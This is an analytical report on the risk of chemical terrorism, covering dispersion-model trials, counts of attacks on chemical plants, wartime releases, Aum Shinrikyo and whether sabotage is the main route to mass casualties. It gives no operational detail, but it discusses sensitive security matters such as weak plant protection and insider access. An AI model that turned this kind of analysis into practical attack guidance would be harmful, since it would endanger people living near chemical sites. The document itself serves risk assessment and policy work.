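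The 2015 and 2016 trials were larger, and researchers used them to test 17 dispersion models, nine from outside the United States, according to *Overview of the Jack Rabbit II (JR II) Field Experiments* (Fox, Hanna and colleagues, 2022). This time they could compare the predictions with measurements. The models simulated the concentrations and the size of the clouds fairly well, and about six did consistently better than the rest, according to *The predictions of numerous dense gas dispersion models were compared* (2020) by the Finnish Meteorological Institute, which developed one of those six.

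Chang and colleagues report that the measured concentrations always fell within the range of the models' predictions, but the highest prediction was typically 10 to 30 times the lowest. Someone who relied on a single model could therefore have been far off. The modellers also had advantages they wouldn't have in an emergency. The organisers told them how much gas had escaped and what the weather was, and the bare desert had little vegetation or rich soil to take up chlorine.

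According to Fox, the trials changed how the models represent the release itself and how they account for chlorine that reacts with or settles on surfaces. The government also paid for laboratory work on how much chlorine soil and plants can absorb, because the desert trials provided little information about that. The department and the Chlorine Institute, an industry body, then used the findings to recalculate the scenarios in a planning guide for chlorine producers, fire departments and local emergency committees.

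Chang and colleagues asked, "Are models wrong, or do we run models wrong?" Their results point mostly to how the models are run. They judged the dispersion predictions generally acceptable, but noted that the details of a real release are often poorly known, that the loss of gas to surfaces remains unclear, and that health effects are highly uncertain even when a model gets the concentrations right. The trials tested where the gas goes but couldn't test how many people it would kill, the number that matters most in the argument about terrorism.

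### Small towns and cities

Early security assessments had relied on the planning figures in companies' risk management plans, and by 2006 the National Research Council thought this had given "misimpressions of the potential consequences of individual events". Its committee accepted that the data might have been useful for a first screening of sites, but said they had also caused significant confusion and alarm among decision makers and the public. It wanted the government to use more suitable data and explain the change clearly.

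Treating Graniteville as the worst that a release could do would be just as misleading. The National Research Council called past accidents "existence proofs (but not necessarily upper bounds)", and that caution applies to the three railcar cases, which all happened in rural areas. The models overestimated the harm to the few people there, but we can infer little from that about the harm where many more people are exposed. Even if a prediction for a city were several times too high, the true toll could still be far above the nine deaths at Graniteville.

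Multiplying Graniteville's death toll would not give a reliable estimate for a city either, because buildings change how gas moves and how much of it people breathe. For the same reason, a model's error may be larger or smaller in a city than in a small town. The committee added that the effects of many toxic substances on children, the elderly and the poor were not well understood, and that disaster models were based on natural disasters and accidents and might not fit a deliberate attack.

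The Bhopal disaster makes thousands of deaths in a city a credible worst case. Tens of thousands can't be ruled out, but no predictive model has a good enough track record to show that such a toll is likely.

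## How often have chemical plants and shipments been attacked, and with what result?

Published counts suggest that terrorists attack a chemical facility about once every two years worldwide. None of the confirmed attacks that researchers have described in detail poisoned large numbers of people. Terrorists have used industrial chemicals far more often than they have attacked chemical facilities, but they mostly bought or stole the chemicals and seldom released them from the plant or vehicle that held them. Armies have done much more damage to chemical plants than terrorists have, with few reported deaths from gas.

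### What the datasets count

Ackerman and colleagues' 2004 study drew on their own catalogue of terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport systems. The National Academies review cites three other counts. Margaret Kosal, who had worked on the 2004 study, counted attacks on chemical facilities. The POICN database covers terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Santos and colleagues analysed the chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database.

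| Dataset | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and colleagues' catalogue | November 1933 to March 2004 | Terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure | 1,874, of which 12 concern the chemical industry |
| Kosal | About 40 years | Reported attacks on chemical facilities | 21 |
| POICN | 1990 to 2020 | Terrorists' interest in, pursuit of and use of chemical weapons | About 400, about half of them actual uses |
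| Santos and colleagues | 1970 to 2015 | Terrorists' actual uses of chemicals | 292 |

None of these totals measures how often someone has deliberately released toxic gas from a plant or shipment. The infrastructure catalogue includes bombings of company offices, which posed no risk of a gas release. It leaves out foiled plots, purely digital attacks, and attacks by states or parties to a civil war. POICN includes unsuccessful plots but leaves out crimes with no ideological motive, such as poisoning a business rival. The National Academies think such crimes are even more common.

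Kosal's figure also can't include attacks after 2007, when it was published, although the National Academies' 2024 review describes it as covering "the past forty years". Kosal was on the research staff of the 2004 study, so the two counts of attacks on facilities probably share many cases and shouldn't be treated as independent evidence.

### Attacks on chemical facilities

Ackerman and colleagues regarded only three of the 12 chemical entries in the infrastructure catalogue as unequivocal terrorist attacks on production plants. Two were at plastics plants, in Lavrion, Greece, in 1974 and in Lima, Peru, in 1983. The third appears to be a 1965 attack on a Bayer site in Uruguay, although their study says the site may have been a warehouse.

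Six more entries are attacks on other company property: three office buildings, a research centre, a factory that assembled torch batteries and a Bayer site in Cologne whose purpose the press didn't report. The last three entries are doubtful in other ways. The first is Bhopal, which the study lists as a probable accident and possible sabotage. The second is a 1990 explosion at a chemical plant in Channelview, Texas, which killed 17 people. A group calling itself the Islamic Liberation Front claimed responsibility eight days later, but investigators found that the explosion was an accident. The third covers attacks on foreign oil workers in Saudi Arabia in 2004, including one by gunmen on an engineering company's offices.

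The deaths in these entries number in the thousands, nearly all of them from Bhopal. The only deaths the study reports from the nine attacks on company property are those of at least two bomb-disposal experts at Lavrion. The Lima attack caused an estimated $30 million in damage, but the researchers found no casualty figure for it. They describe no toxic release in any of the nine attacks.

The study also mentions an attack that may have released toxic material but isn't in the catalogue. In 2000 the US Justice Department reported that FARC, a Colombian rebel group, had blown up a pesticide warehouse in the town of Une, and that 9,000 people had to leave to avoid being poisoned. Ackerman and colleagues left it out because they found no other public record of it. If a release big enough to empty a town can go almost unrecorded, the catalogue may well have missed others, especially in poor countries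 or ones at war.

The Justice Department went further in the same report, writing that people had tried to use chemical releases from individual facilities as "makeshift WMD both domestically and abroad". The catalogue contains no clear example of this. Both could be right, since the department may have meant foiled plots and wartime attacks, which the catalogue excludes by design. The department's statement is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show that any of them worked.

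### Chemicals that attackers bought or stole

At least 90 of the roughly 200 uses in POICN involved toxic industrial chemicals or similar materials. Most of these can't have been attacks on chemical plants, although people who argue that plants are in danger sometimes cite figures like this one. Kosal found only 21 attacks on chemical facilities in four decades, while POICN records more than four times as many uses of industrial chemicals in three decades.

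A "use" in the database was not necessarily an attempt to kill. In 24 cases the substance was butyric acid, which is better known for its stench than its toxicity. Most federal agencies that the National Academies surveyed agreed that terrorists planning chemical attacks tend to be opportunists who misuse what they can get.

The clearest examples of attacks with diverted chemicals come from Iraq. Between October 2006 and mid-2007, insurgents there set off more than a dozen bombs containing chlorine, which Iraq needed to treat its water. Dozens of people died. American officials attributed nearly all the deaths to the explosions rather than the gas, but the chlorine made hundreds of people ill, including about 350 who needed treatment after attacks on one day in March 2007.

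The Iraqi bombings support part of the sabotage argument, because the insurgents repeatedly used an industrial chemical as a weapon without having to make it. But they didn't cause a release from a plant or bulk storage, and ordinary bombs caused most of the casualties the attacks are remembered for. Preventing chlorine theft might have stopped some of these attacks, but protecting storage tanks from damage would have made no difference.

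In Syria, too, the attackers used an industrial chemical that they already had. *Chemical, biological and health security threats*, a chapter by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reports that OPCW investigators had confirmed 20 uses of chemical weapons there, of which 14 involved chlorine, three sarin and three sulfur mustard. Chlorine's share was therefore 70%, lower than the 90% or more that the National Academies cite for all the attacks in the war. The gap could reflect which attacks the investigators could confirm.

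### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known group to make its own warfare agent is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited trained scientists and built a plant to produce sarin. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and fatally injuring an eighth, who died years later. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The subway attack is usually said to have killed 13 people, or 14 including a victim who died in 2020. More than 5,000 people went to hospital, many of them with no sign of poisoning.

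The Tokyo attack therefore passes the threshold of 1,000 people killed or injured only if a large share of those who went to hospital count as injured. Its death toll was close to that of the Graniteville accident, which killed nine. The comparison illustrates the sabotage argument, since Aum spent years and a great deal of money to kill about as many people as a chlorine accident did. But it doesn't show that Aum could have caused such an accident on purpose, or that an attempt would have killed as many people.

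POICN links Aum to 28 chemical incidents, 16 of which were uses. The database records only four uses of sarin by anyone, so at least 12 of Aum's 16 must have involved other chemicals. None of those came near the toll in Tokyo. Aum usually failed to kill many people, even though it had its own chemists and production plant.

The National Academies suggest a reason why Aum didn't save itself the trouble of making a weapon by attacking a chemical plant. Among the factors that push terrorists towards chemical weapons, they give the most weight to leaders' fascination with chemicals, an ideology that specifically involves chemical weapons, and a wish to avenge a chemical attack. A group with such a fascination may be drawn partly to making the weapon, so an easier way to kill the same number of people would not be a substitute. This is speculation about motive, but it is a reason to doubt that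 a would-be poisoner will always choose the easiest route.

### Chemical plants in war

The infrastructure catalogue excludes wartime attacks, such as those on the Petrokemija fertiliser plant at Kutina, Croatia. *Toxic Warfare*, a 2002 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reports that Serbian forces attacked the plant six times between 1993 and 1995. The plant held ammonia, several strong acids and other hazardous substances, but the study's account of the attacks mentions no deaths from poisoning.

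Serbian forces also struck a chemical plant near a town that the study calls Jovan. That attack released 72 tons of ammonia, a fifth more than the chlorine that escaped at Graniteville, and 32,000 residents had to leave. The study mentions no deaths there either. The attackers destroyed all 38 storage tanks at the oil refinery in Sisak, Croatia. According to American modellers, lethal concentrations would have covered a wide area if the attacks had also destroyed the containers of stored chemicals. That may be right, but models of the time overestimated the deaths at Graniteville.

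*Toxic Warfare* needs some care as a source. It states as fact that an employee sabotaged the Bhopal plant, and its accounts of Croatia rely mostly on a draft US Army field manual. It describes itself as a qualitative overview that does not try to estimate risks. The lack of reported deaths in its account of Kutina is therefore weaker evidence that nobody died there than a medical survey that found no victims would be.

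The same study describes one of the few recorded attacks on a large chemical shipment. In January 2000, Chechen fighters trying to slow a Russian advance blew up railway cars carrying a chlorine solution and petroleum, which released clouds of toxic gas. The study gives no casualty figures. Its sources for Chechnya are largely Russian, and the two sides accused each other of using ammonia and chlorine. During the Bosnian war, forces defending the city of Tuzla tried to deter a Serb attack by threatening to release chlorine from railway tank cars if one came, even though a release would have hurt many people on their own side.

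NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia did lasting damage to an industrial complex at Pančevo, a town with an oil refinery, a petrochemical plant and a fertiliser factory. According to a news report archived by India Environment Portal, civil defence officials organised an evacuation on 18 April, the day after the petrochemical plant was first hit, and provided buses each night for people without cars. Yugoslav officials warned of an ecological catastrophe.

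According to the United Nations' *Briefing by Chairman of UNEP/Habitat Balkans Task Force* (1999), the war had not caused an environmental catastrophe across the region as a whole, but pollution at Pančevo and three other places threatened people's health. At Pančevo, mercury and an industrial solvent were leaking into the Danube. The chairman, Pekka Haavisto, said that fires at bombed plants had released a lot of sulphur dioxide and lead, though not at alarming levels. The task force's field missions began in July, after the bombing had ended, so it could sample soil and water but not the smoke that residents had breathed. Its findings are therefore good evidence about long-term pollution but much weaker evidence about brief exposure to gas.

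### Ukraine and Russia

The best-documented toxic release of the war in Ukraine happened early on 21 March 2022, when a Russian attack caused an ammonia leak at the Sumykhimprom plant in the north-eastern city of Sumy. According to the Kyiv Independent, the regional governor estimated that the affected area extended about 2.5 km from the site and included two villages. The governor told people in that area to take shelter. The wind kept the ammonia away from most of Sumy, and the governor said the city was in no danger.

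Three hours after the leak began, repair work was under way and emergency crews were bringing down the ammonia cloud. Ukrinform's *State Emergency Service* reports one injury, to an employee of the plant. A company statement carried by LB.ua (2022) also reports one injury and says the plant had suspended operations on 24 February, the first day of the invasion. The accounts disagree on whether the attack came from aircraft or artillery. They come from a government at war and a company with a reputation to protect, but many deaths in two villages would have been hard to hide, and Ukraine had strong reason to publicise them.

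Other releases in 2022 are less well documented. Nitric acid leaked at Rubizhne in April. At the end of May, an air strike on Severodonetsk blew up a tank of nitric acid, and the authorities told residents across the city to stay indoors. Both cities were on the front line, where doctors and journalists could hardly keep an accurate count of lung injuries.

The outcome of an attack can depend heavily on what is still stored at the site, as it did at a fertiliser plant in Horlivka, in occupied eastern Ukraine. CEOBS's *Stirol Chemical Plant*, a case study by a British charity that tracks environmental damage from war, records repeated strikes on the plant between April 2022 and August 2023. The strikes damaged at least 8% of the buildings, but nobody reported an ammonia release. The plant had been idle since 2014. A local official in the occupation administration said that all its ammonia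 had gone to Odesa that year, and the Ukrainian pipeline operator confirmed in 2018 that the pipe to the plant was empty.

In 2013, when the Horlivka plant was still working, an industrial accident there released ammonia that killed five people and put 23 in hospital. That peacetime accident did more reported toxic harm than all the later strikes on the plant. The comparison is imperfect because, as CEOBS notes, the area no longer has ground-based ammonia sensors and the occupation authorities have repeatedly played down the risks from damage there. When the authorities announced in January 2024 that they would reopen the plant, they said it would store no ammonia. CEOBS says one reason was an attack on an ammonia pipeline in June 2023.

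Strikes on chemical plants continued in 2025 and 2026, when Ukrainian drones repeatedly hit Russian plants that make fertiliser and ingredients for explosives. The Ukrainian military said it aimed to cut Russia's ammunition production. Russian officials mostly reported fires, damage and interrupted production. No mass poisoning from these strikes is well documented, but this lack of reports is only weak evidence that gas harmed few people, because Russian regional governments have tended to say little about drone damage and outsiders can't visit the sites.

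### Why the toll has been low

These wartime attacks are some evidence of how often damage to a chemical plant leads to mass poisoning, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if poisoning were the goal. The attackers generally wanted to stop production, destroy fuel or weaken an economy. People living nearby often knew an attack was likely, and some had already left. Managers had shut plants down or moved dangerous stock elsewhere. A terrorist attack in peacetime might come without warning at a plant in full operation. But armies can attack a plant with far more force than any terrorist group can, and they have done so repeatedly without causing another Bhopal. It seems safe to conclude that heavy damage to a chemical site does not automatically kill many people nearby.

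For terrorism, the simplest explanation for the low toll is that very few people have tried. A small number of attempts also limits what anyone can learn from them. Suppose that each attack on a chemical facility has the same chance, p, of causing mass casualties, and that the attacks are independent. The chance of seeing no such disaster in n attacks is then:

(1 − p)^n

Suppose none of the 21 attacks in Kosal's data caused mass casualties. At the usual 95% confidence level, p, the chance that an attack causes mass casualties, could still be as high as 13%, or about one in eight. If only the three clear attacks on production plants are counted, p could be as high as 63%. The record contains even less information than the formula implies, because p varies a great deal with the attacker and the site, and most of these attackers weren't trying to release gas.

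The known attackers mostly had aims that poisoning a plant's neighbours would have defeated. According to Ackerman and colleagues, all three groups that attacked production plants mainly opposed their own governments. Bayer was a frequent target partly because militants in Latin America associated it with the United States, although it is a German company. The Revolutionary Cells, a German group, bombed the offices of Hoechst, another chemical company, to protest against an economic summit. Ackerman and colleagues note that the group chose buildings that housed managers rather than workers. The Peace Conquerors, an environmental group, said their bomb at a Union Carbide factory in Australia was revenge for Bhopal.

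Even groups that want to kill large numbers of people seldom choose chemicals. The National Academies describe terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials as extremely rare compared with terrorism as a whole, and give several reasons. Guns and explosives usually serve a group's goals well enough, and most groups are reluctant to experiment. They may also fear reprisals, losing supporters or injuring their own members. Most of these reasons apply as much to a release from a chemical plant as to a homemade weapon, although a group that attacked a plant would not need to spend years developing a weapon.

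The record gives less support to the idea that a mass-casualty release is harder to cause than it looks. Some experts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons* think terrorists are unlikely to cause mass casualties with chemicals because they would need too large a volume. That is a good objection to homemade weapons, but it applies poorly to attacks on bulk storage, where large amounts are already on site. Ackerman and colleagues give a better reason for doubt. Attackers would need some understanding of the industry and the site, and even if they got in, the plant's automatic safeguards might limit the harm. But Ackerman and colleagues also thought that causing a major accident might take little expertise, and they had too few cases to show which point matters more.

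Good security does little to explain why attacks on chemical facilities were so rare up to 2004. Ackerman and colleagues found that most facilities were poorly protected compared with other high-value targets, and that the 2001 attacks had done little to change this. Yet they knew of no successful terrorist attack on a chemical facility in the United States. Other defences helped in wartime, when officials moved people and chemicals out of the way and emergency crews contained leaks.

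Luck also played some part in these outcomes. The wind mattered at Sumy, and the plant's shutdown a month earlier may have too. So few large releases are on record that a different outcome in one of them could change the overall results, just as Bhopal accounts for nearly all the deaths in the 2004 catalogue.

The evidence on terrorism suggests that the toll has been low because few people have attempted these attacks and few attackers have wanted to poison people, more than because the attacks are difficult or security is good. If would-be attackers have failed because they lacked knowledge, an AI model that supplied it could make attacks more common or more deadly. If hardly anyone has wanted to carry out such an attack, the same model would change little until somebody did, and the low toll so far would not help predict what happened after that.

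## Is sabotage the main route to a mass-casualty release?

The answer depends on what "main" means. It could mean the most frequent kind of attack, the kind that could kill the most people at once, or the kind with the highest expected toll, which is the long-run average number of deaths given how rare and how deadly such attacks are. Writers on chemical terrorism often switch between these meanings, and a fact that supports calling sabotage the main route under one meaning can count against it under another.

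Instead of sabotaging a plant or shipment, a group can steal or buy an industrial chemical and release it somewhere else (both called theft here), or it can produce its own warfare agent. Official studies seldom compare all three routes. The National Research Council committee, which expected large releases to cause by far the most casualties, considered only lawful civilian chemical activities and left out military agents. It therefore had grounds to rank sabotage above theft, but it didn't compare sabotage with production. The range of possible harm that Homeland Security officials gave the GAO covers chemicals that someone releases, steals or diverts, so it isn't an estimate for sabotage alone.

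### One set of numbers, three rankings

The expected toll of a route is a product of three quantities:

expected deaths per decade = attempts per decade × chance of success × deaths if successful

The numbers in this table are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. "Success" means that the attack kills someone with the chemical.

| Route | Attempts per decade | Chance of success | Deaths if successful | Expected deaths per decade |
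|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 40 | 50% | 1 | 20 |
| Production | 4 | 25% | 50 | 50 |
| Sabotage | 2 | 1% | 2,000 | 40 |

The main route depends on the measure used, so analysts who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about which it is. Theft happens most often, sabotage could cause the worst single attack, and production has the largest expected toll, although it comes second on the other two measures.

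The ranking by expected toll also depends heavily on the assumed chance that sabotage succeeds. If that chance is 2% instead of 1%, the expected toll of sabotage doubles to 80 deaths a decade and it ranks first. At 0.5%, the toll falls to 20 and sabotage ties with theft for last. We could hardly tell these rates apart from experience, because we should expect 40 years without a disaster under all three. Two attempts a decade make eight in 40 years, and the chance that all eight fail is 85% at a 2% success rate, 92% at 1% and 96% at 0.5%.

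The assumed death toll matters just as much. Suppose that one successful attack in ten kills 2,000 people and the other nine kill ten each. The average toll is then 209, and the expected toll of sabotage drops from 40 deaths a decade to about four. Accidents give some reason to think that real releases are uneven in this way, since Bhopal killed thousands and most large chlorine releases killed few people or none. Treating the worst known accident as the typical result of a successful attack will greatly overstate the expected toll.

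### The case for sabotage

Supporters of the sabotage argument first point to quantity. A saboteur doesn't have to make anything and, unlike a thief, isn't limited to the amount they can take away.

They can then point to Bhopal. Even the lowest official count, 2,259 immediate deaths, is more than 160 times the death toll of Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. An attacker might also kill more people than an accident would, by leaving less to chance.

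The comparison with Tokyo is less fair than it looks, because it sets the worst result of a very large sample against the worst result of a very small one. The more often something happens, the more extreme its worst case is likely to be. Bhopal is the worst accident in the history of an industry with tens of thousands of sites in the United States alone, while the POICN database of chemical and other unconventional terrorism records only 19 uses of mustard agent and the nerve agents sarin and VX in three decades. The gap disappears in more ordinary cases. The three American railcar accidents that modellers have studied most closely killed fewer than ten people each, while Aum's two main sarin attacks killed eight people in one case and 13 or 14 in the other.

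The National Research Council committee noted, however, that the toll would still depend on things attackers couldn't control, such as the weather and how well the emergency services had prepared. Bhopal therefore gives little guidance on what an attempt at sabotage would do on average.

Much of the literature has the same bias towards consequences. Ackerman and colleagues found that very little of the writing on terrorism dealt with attacks on chemical facilities, and that most of what did appeared after September 11, 2001. It described what a successful attack might do or how poorly companies guarded their sites, but almost none of it examined in any depth why terrorists would want to attack one. That was in 2004, but the pattern helps explain why the argument that sabotage is the main route is much better developed on severity than on likelihood.

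### The case against sabotage

Sceptics can reply that hardly anyone attempts sabotage, and that poisoning has killed almost nobody in the known terrorist attacks on chemical facilities. The only non-state attack with a good claim to be a mass-casualty release is the one in Tokyo, where Aum made its own agent rather than sabotaging a plant or shipment.

The rarity of attempts is strong evidence that sabotage is not common, but it doesn't show how bad a successful attack would be. It is also a weaker guide to the future, because attackers' aims can change. In 2004, Ackerman and colleagues saw signs of interest from al-Qaeda and several other groups, and thought such a change might already be happening. More than 20 years later, no terrorist group is known to have caused a mass-casualty release from a chemical plant, which suggests that this kind of interest often doesn't lead to a successful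 attack.

Nor should much weight rest on production's single success. One attack, more than 30 years ago, can't establish a rate.

Sceptics can also point to the finding, cited by the National Academies, that nerve agents have killed more people per attack than industrial chemicals. But most of the attacks with industrial chemicals used amounts that someone had bought or stolen, so their low death toll is mainly evidence against purchase and theft, rather than sabotage, as routes to mass casualties.

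The comparison also counts only attacks that took place, so it leaves out everyone who tried to make a nerve agent and failed. POICN lists 20 incidents in which terrorists sought, pursued or used sarin, and only four ended in use. For chlorine, 27 of 41 incidents ended in use. These numbers are rough, because an abandoned plan to use a common chemical may attract less attention than an abandoned plan to make sarin. But they show why deaths per attack can mislead, since a route that usually fails before the attack can look very dangerous if we count only the times it worked.

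### Why most attackers use neither

On a third view, sabotage and production are both minor threats. The National Academies describe the choice of weapon as a series of decisions. Terrorists first choose between familiar weapons, such as guns and explosives, and something new, and only a small proportion choose something new. Some of those keep a conventional weapon and change the tactic, as the September 11 hijackers did. Others look for an unconventional weapon and then choose among chemical, biological, radiological and other kinds, so few attackers end up choosing a chemical.

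The U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment (2026), published in March, fits this view. The Intelligence Community judges that the most likely terrorist attack in the United States would come from a lone offender already living there. The assessment's main example is the New Orleans attack on New Year's Day 2025, which killed 15 people, slightly more than the Tokyo subway attack did. It also cites the November 2015 attacks around Paris, which killed 130. Its discussion of terrorism mentions no chemical attack. A separate part about governments covers chemical weapons and reports that Russian forces have used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian troops since 2022.

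The European figures are similar. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in the EU in 2025. Fifteen were stabbings, 11 bombings, seven arson attacks and five shootings. Two involved property damage, one involved a vehicle, and governments didn't specify the method in the remaining four. The 22 completed attacks killed six people. Lone attackers carried out more than half of these completed attacks, usually with a blade.

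The UK Cabinet Office has also judged terrorists more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised explosives than chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. That judgment appears in *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry in an earlier edition of Britain's national risk register. A UK government news story about an emergency exercise calls a CBRN attack "significantly less likely than a conventional attack", but still a major threat to national security.

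These assessments are good evidence about which attacks are common, but much weaker evidence about expected casualties. The American assessment concentrates on the coming year and Europol's count describes the past one, and a year or two of data will almost never include a rare disaster. For example, a count taken in India in 1983 would not have shown the risk of the Bhopal disaster the following year.

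Another difficulty is that the official categories treat sabotage inconsistently. The British government's risk register lists an attack on a chemical plant under conventional attacks on infrastructure, separately from CBRN attacks, while the news story groups a release of hazardous materials with chemical and biological weapons. When officials say that conventional attacks are likelier than chemical ones, it isn't always clear which category includes sabotage. A group could attack a chemical site without deciding to use a chemical weapon, as seems to have happened in most of the attacks in the catalogue used by Ackerman and colleagues.

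Some analysts think chemical attacks get too little attention. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI developers concentrate on a lone terrorist who starts a pandemic and neglect more probable dangers, including chemical and explosive attacks. *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm*, an article on the Polish defence news site Defence24, lists chemical and biological agents among the threats Europol has overlooked, although its author is more worried about the biological ones. Both are opinion pieces, and neither estimates how likely a chemical attack is. Hersman and Nelson's chemical example is building and using a weapon like sarin, and their argument gives no reason to rank sabotage above production as a threat.

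### How governments weigh likelihood against harm

The British register comes closest to separating the different meanings of "main", because officials score each risk's likelihood and impact on separate scales. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines the likelihood of a deliberate attack as the chance that it occurs within two years. Impact runs from one (minor) to five (catastrophic). The guide lists terrorist attacks in public places, CBRN attacks and conventional attacks on infrastructure among the country's most significant risks. Because impact also counts, the list can include an attack that is far less likely than a stabbing.

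Multiplying the two scores does not give an expected death toll. The impact score reflects the most severe of seven kinds of harm, which include economic damage and disruption of essential services, so a high score need not mean many deaths. Officials also score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of each risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Those extremes could account for much of the expected death toll from sabotage.

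In the earlier edition of the register, the UK Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack on chemicals infrastructure* describes a reasonable worst case in which a release from a major installation harms people and animals, increases demand on health services and forces some residents to leave for a short time. The entry mentions lasting injuries but no deaths. The Cabinet Office describes potentially large numbers of deaths for a smaller-scale chemical attack, whereas we would expect the reverse if sabotage were the main route to mass casualties.

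This evidence isn't decisive, because both descriptions are brief and general, and the one for chemical attacks doesn't specify whether the poison would be a warfare agent or an industrial chemical. The Cabinet Office also says there has been no malicious attack on chemicals infrastructure, which must mean in Britain, so its scenario for such an attack can't be based on British experience. Still, the evidence shows that a government with access to intelligence doesn't necessarily regard a plant release as the worst chemical attack it might face.

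The United States has gone further towards calculating expected tolls. According to a working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), Homeland Security supplied estimates in 2011 of how likely five kinds of CBRN event were and of the deaths, injuries and economic losses each would cause. The unclassified description omits the numbers. The estimates for rare attacks would in any case have depended heavily on expert judgement, because there were so few past cases.

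Officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security responsible for the chemical sector, told the GAO in 2026 that a terrorist attack by an insider at a chemical plant was a significant risk because the government no longer checks whether plant workers have terrorist ties. This judgement is about weaker protection and doesn't show that more people want to carry out such an attack. It also doesn't show whether sabotage is a greater danger than theft, because an insider might do either.

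### Whether AI changes the ranking

AI could alter the ranking by making one route easier than the others. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, argues that an attacker who uses generative AI still needs controlled materials, suitable equipment and practical skill to make an agent. In Alexe's account, AI changes the early stage, when an attacker gathers information and works out whether a plan is feasible. The attacker can now do this by asking a chatbot follow-up questions, which is harder for the authorities to notice than suspicious purchases or visits to a laboratory.

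Alexe's main example is a plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up in November 2025. A doctor allegedly tried to make ricin, a plant toxin, and consulted search engines and at least one AI chatbot. Investigators concluded that he had not isolated the toxin when he was arrested. Alexe also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, generally because the attackers' preparations were crude.

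This supports the view that production is hard even with a chatbot, but it is limited evidence about AI. We can't tell from one failed plot how much the chatbot helped, and police stopped the plot before it was complete. Most of Alexe's other examples concern biology, where the practical difficulties are different. Europol reports that extremists have used AI applications for preliminary research into attacks, as well as for propaganda.

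If the physical obstacles to production remain, sabotage keeps its main advantage, which is that someone else has already made the chemical. But a saboteur still has to get to a large store of chemicals, and a chatbot can't remove that physical obstacle by explaining chemistry. AI might raise the number of attempts or the chance of success on any of the three routes in the invented table, but there is too little evidence to say which would rise most.

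### Which meaning the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that sabotage is not the most frequent route, since recorded uses of industrial chemicals as weapons far outnumber recorded attacks on chemical facilities. Both counts are incomplete, but researchers would have had to miss scores of attacks on plants for sabotage to be more frequent. Sabotage may even be rarer than the production of chemical agents, because attacks on facilities are about as frequent as the 19 recorded uses of sarin, mustard agent and VX, and most attacks on facilities released nothing. Each of these routes accounts for a very small share of all terrorism.

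The expected death toll from sabotage is unknown. Kosal's count of attacks on chemical facilities averages roughly five a decade, and the chance that each one causes mass casualties could, on that record, be as high as 13%. That would mean up to 0.7 disasters a decade. At that upper limit, the expected toll would be about 1,600 deaths a decade if each disaster killed as many people as the lowest official count for Bhopal, or about six if a typical one killed as few as Graniteville. The higher figure is almost certainly far too high, but the record doesn't exclude it. With a range from zero to 1,600, sabotage could rank first or last among the three routes, and narrowing that range requires a judgement about future attackers.

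The claim is strongest for the highest possible death toll. The evidence that sabotage could kill more people than theft is fairly strong, because far more of the chemical is present. The evidence is only moderate that it could kill more than a homemade warfare agent. An industrial release has killed thousands and no non-state chemical attack has come close, but so few groups have produced an agent that nobody knows what a competent group could do.

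## What would an attacker need besides chemistry, and who holds it?

Most would-be attackers might lack something other than knowledge, such as a job at a chemical plant, which a book or chatbot can't provide. So even if sabotage spares an attacker the work of making a poison, that doesn't necessarily make knowledge of plants and shipments critical.

### Knowledge, access and skill

Besides motive, a saboteur might draw on five broad kinds of knowledge, access and skill. The entries in this table are rough generalisations because practice varies between companies and countries.

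| Class | Who holds it | How public it is | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chemistry | Anyone with a school or university education in it | Almost entirely public | Over decades |
| General process engineering and safety | Engineers, regulators, insurers, universities | Mostly public, with some company manuals kept private | Over years or decades |
| Facts about one site or shipment | The operator, its contractors, some officials and emergency services | Mixed: companies must disclose some hazards, but security details are confidential | Months or years for a site, days for a shipment |
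| Physical access and trust | Employees, contractors, drivers, approved visitors | Not something anyone can publish | As soon as the employer withdraws it |
| Skill with computer systems | IT and control specialists, security researchers, criminals, and now AI models | General skills are public, while details of one network are private | Slowly for general skills, quickly for the details |

Process engineering covers running chemical reactions and handling materials on an industrial scale. Its safety branch aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. Universities teach both, and accident investigators publish what went wrong at one plant so that others can avoid it. Keeping this knowledge from attackers would also keep it from the people who prevent accidents, which have killed far more people than sabotage has.

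Far fewer people know the facts about a particular site, and those facts change. The US security rules in force until 2023 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) required each high-risk site to audit its compliance with its security plan every year and revise the plan on a fixed schedule, so officials evidently expected plans to go out of date before long.

Some of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and much of that is lost when they leave. Chemical companies told the GAO that their long-standing federal contacts had known their individual facilities very well. One company recalled a fire that spread from an illegal campfire to its perimeter fence. Its federal contact quickly brought in the police, the fire service, other local and state responders, and the railway company that owned the land next door. The company said it would not have known whom to call.

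Physical access and trust differ in kind from the other four classes because an employer can check a person before giving them and can take them back later. Attackers can also try to force their way in without anyone's trust, as armies do.

A single person can hold several of the five. An experienced plant worker may understand the process, know the site and have permission to be there. An outsider who has studied process engineering for years still has neither the local knowledge nor the permission. Information from a book or an AI model would therefore help an insider least, and it would not give an outsider access.

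### Where chemistry comes back in

Chemical knowledge and facility knowledge overlap, since process engineering is partly chemistry. An engineer can't judge whether a storage system is safe without knowing how the substance inside behaves.

American officials also relied on chemistry when deciding which sites needed protection. The rules listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest", grouped by three concerns: release, theft or diversion, and sabotage. They included ordinary industrial chemicals as well as warfare agents and their ingredients. According to the GAO, whether a site counted as high-risk depended mainly on the quantities and concentrations of these chemicals it held or planned to hold.

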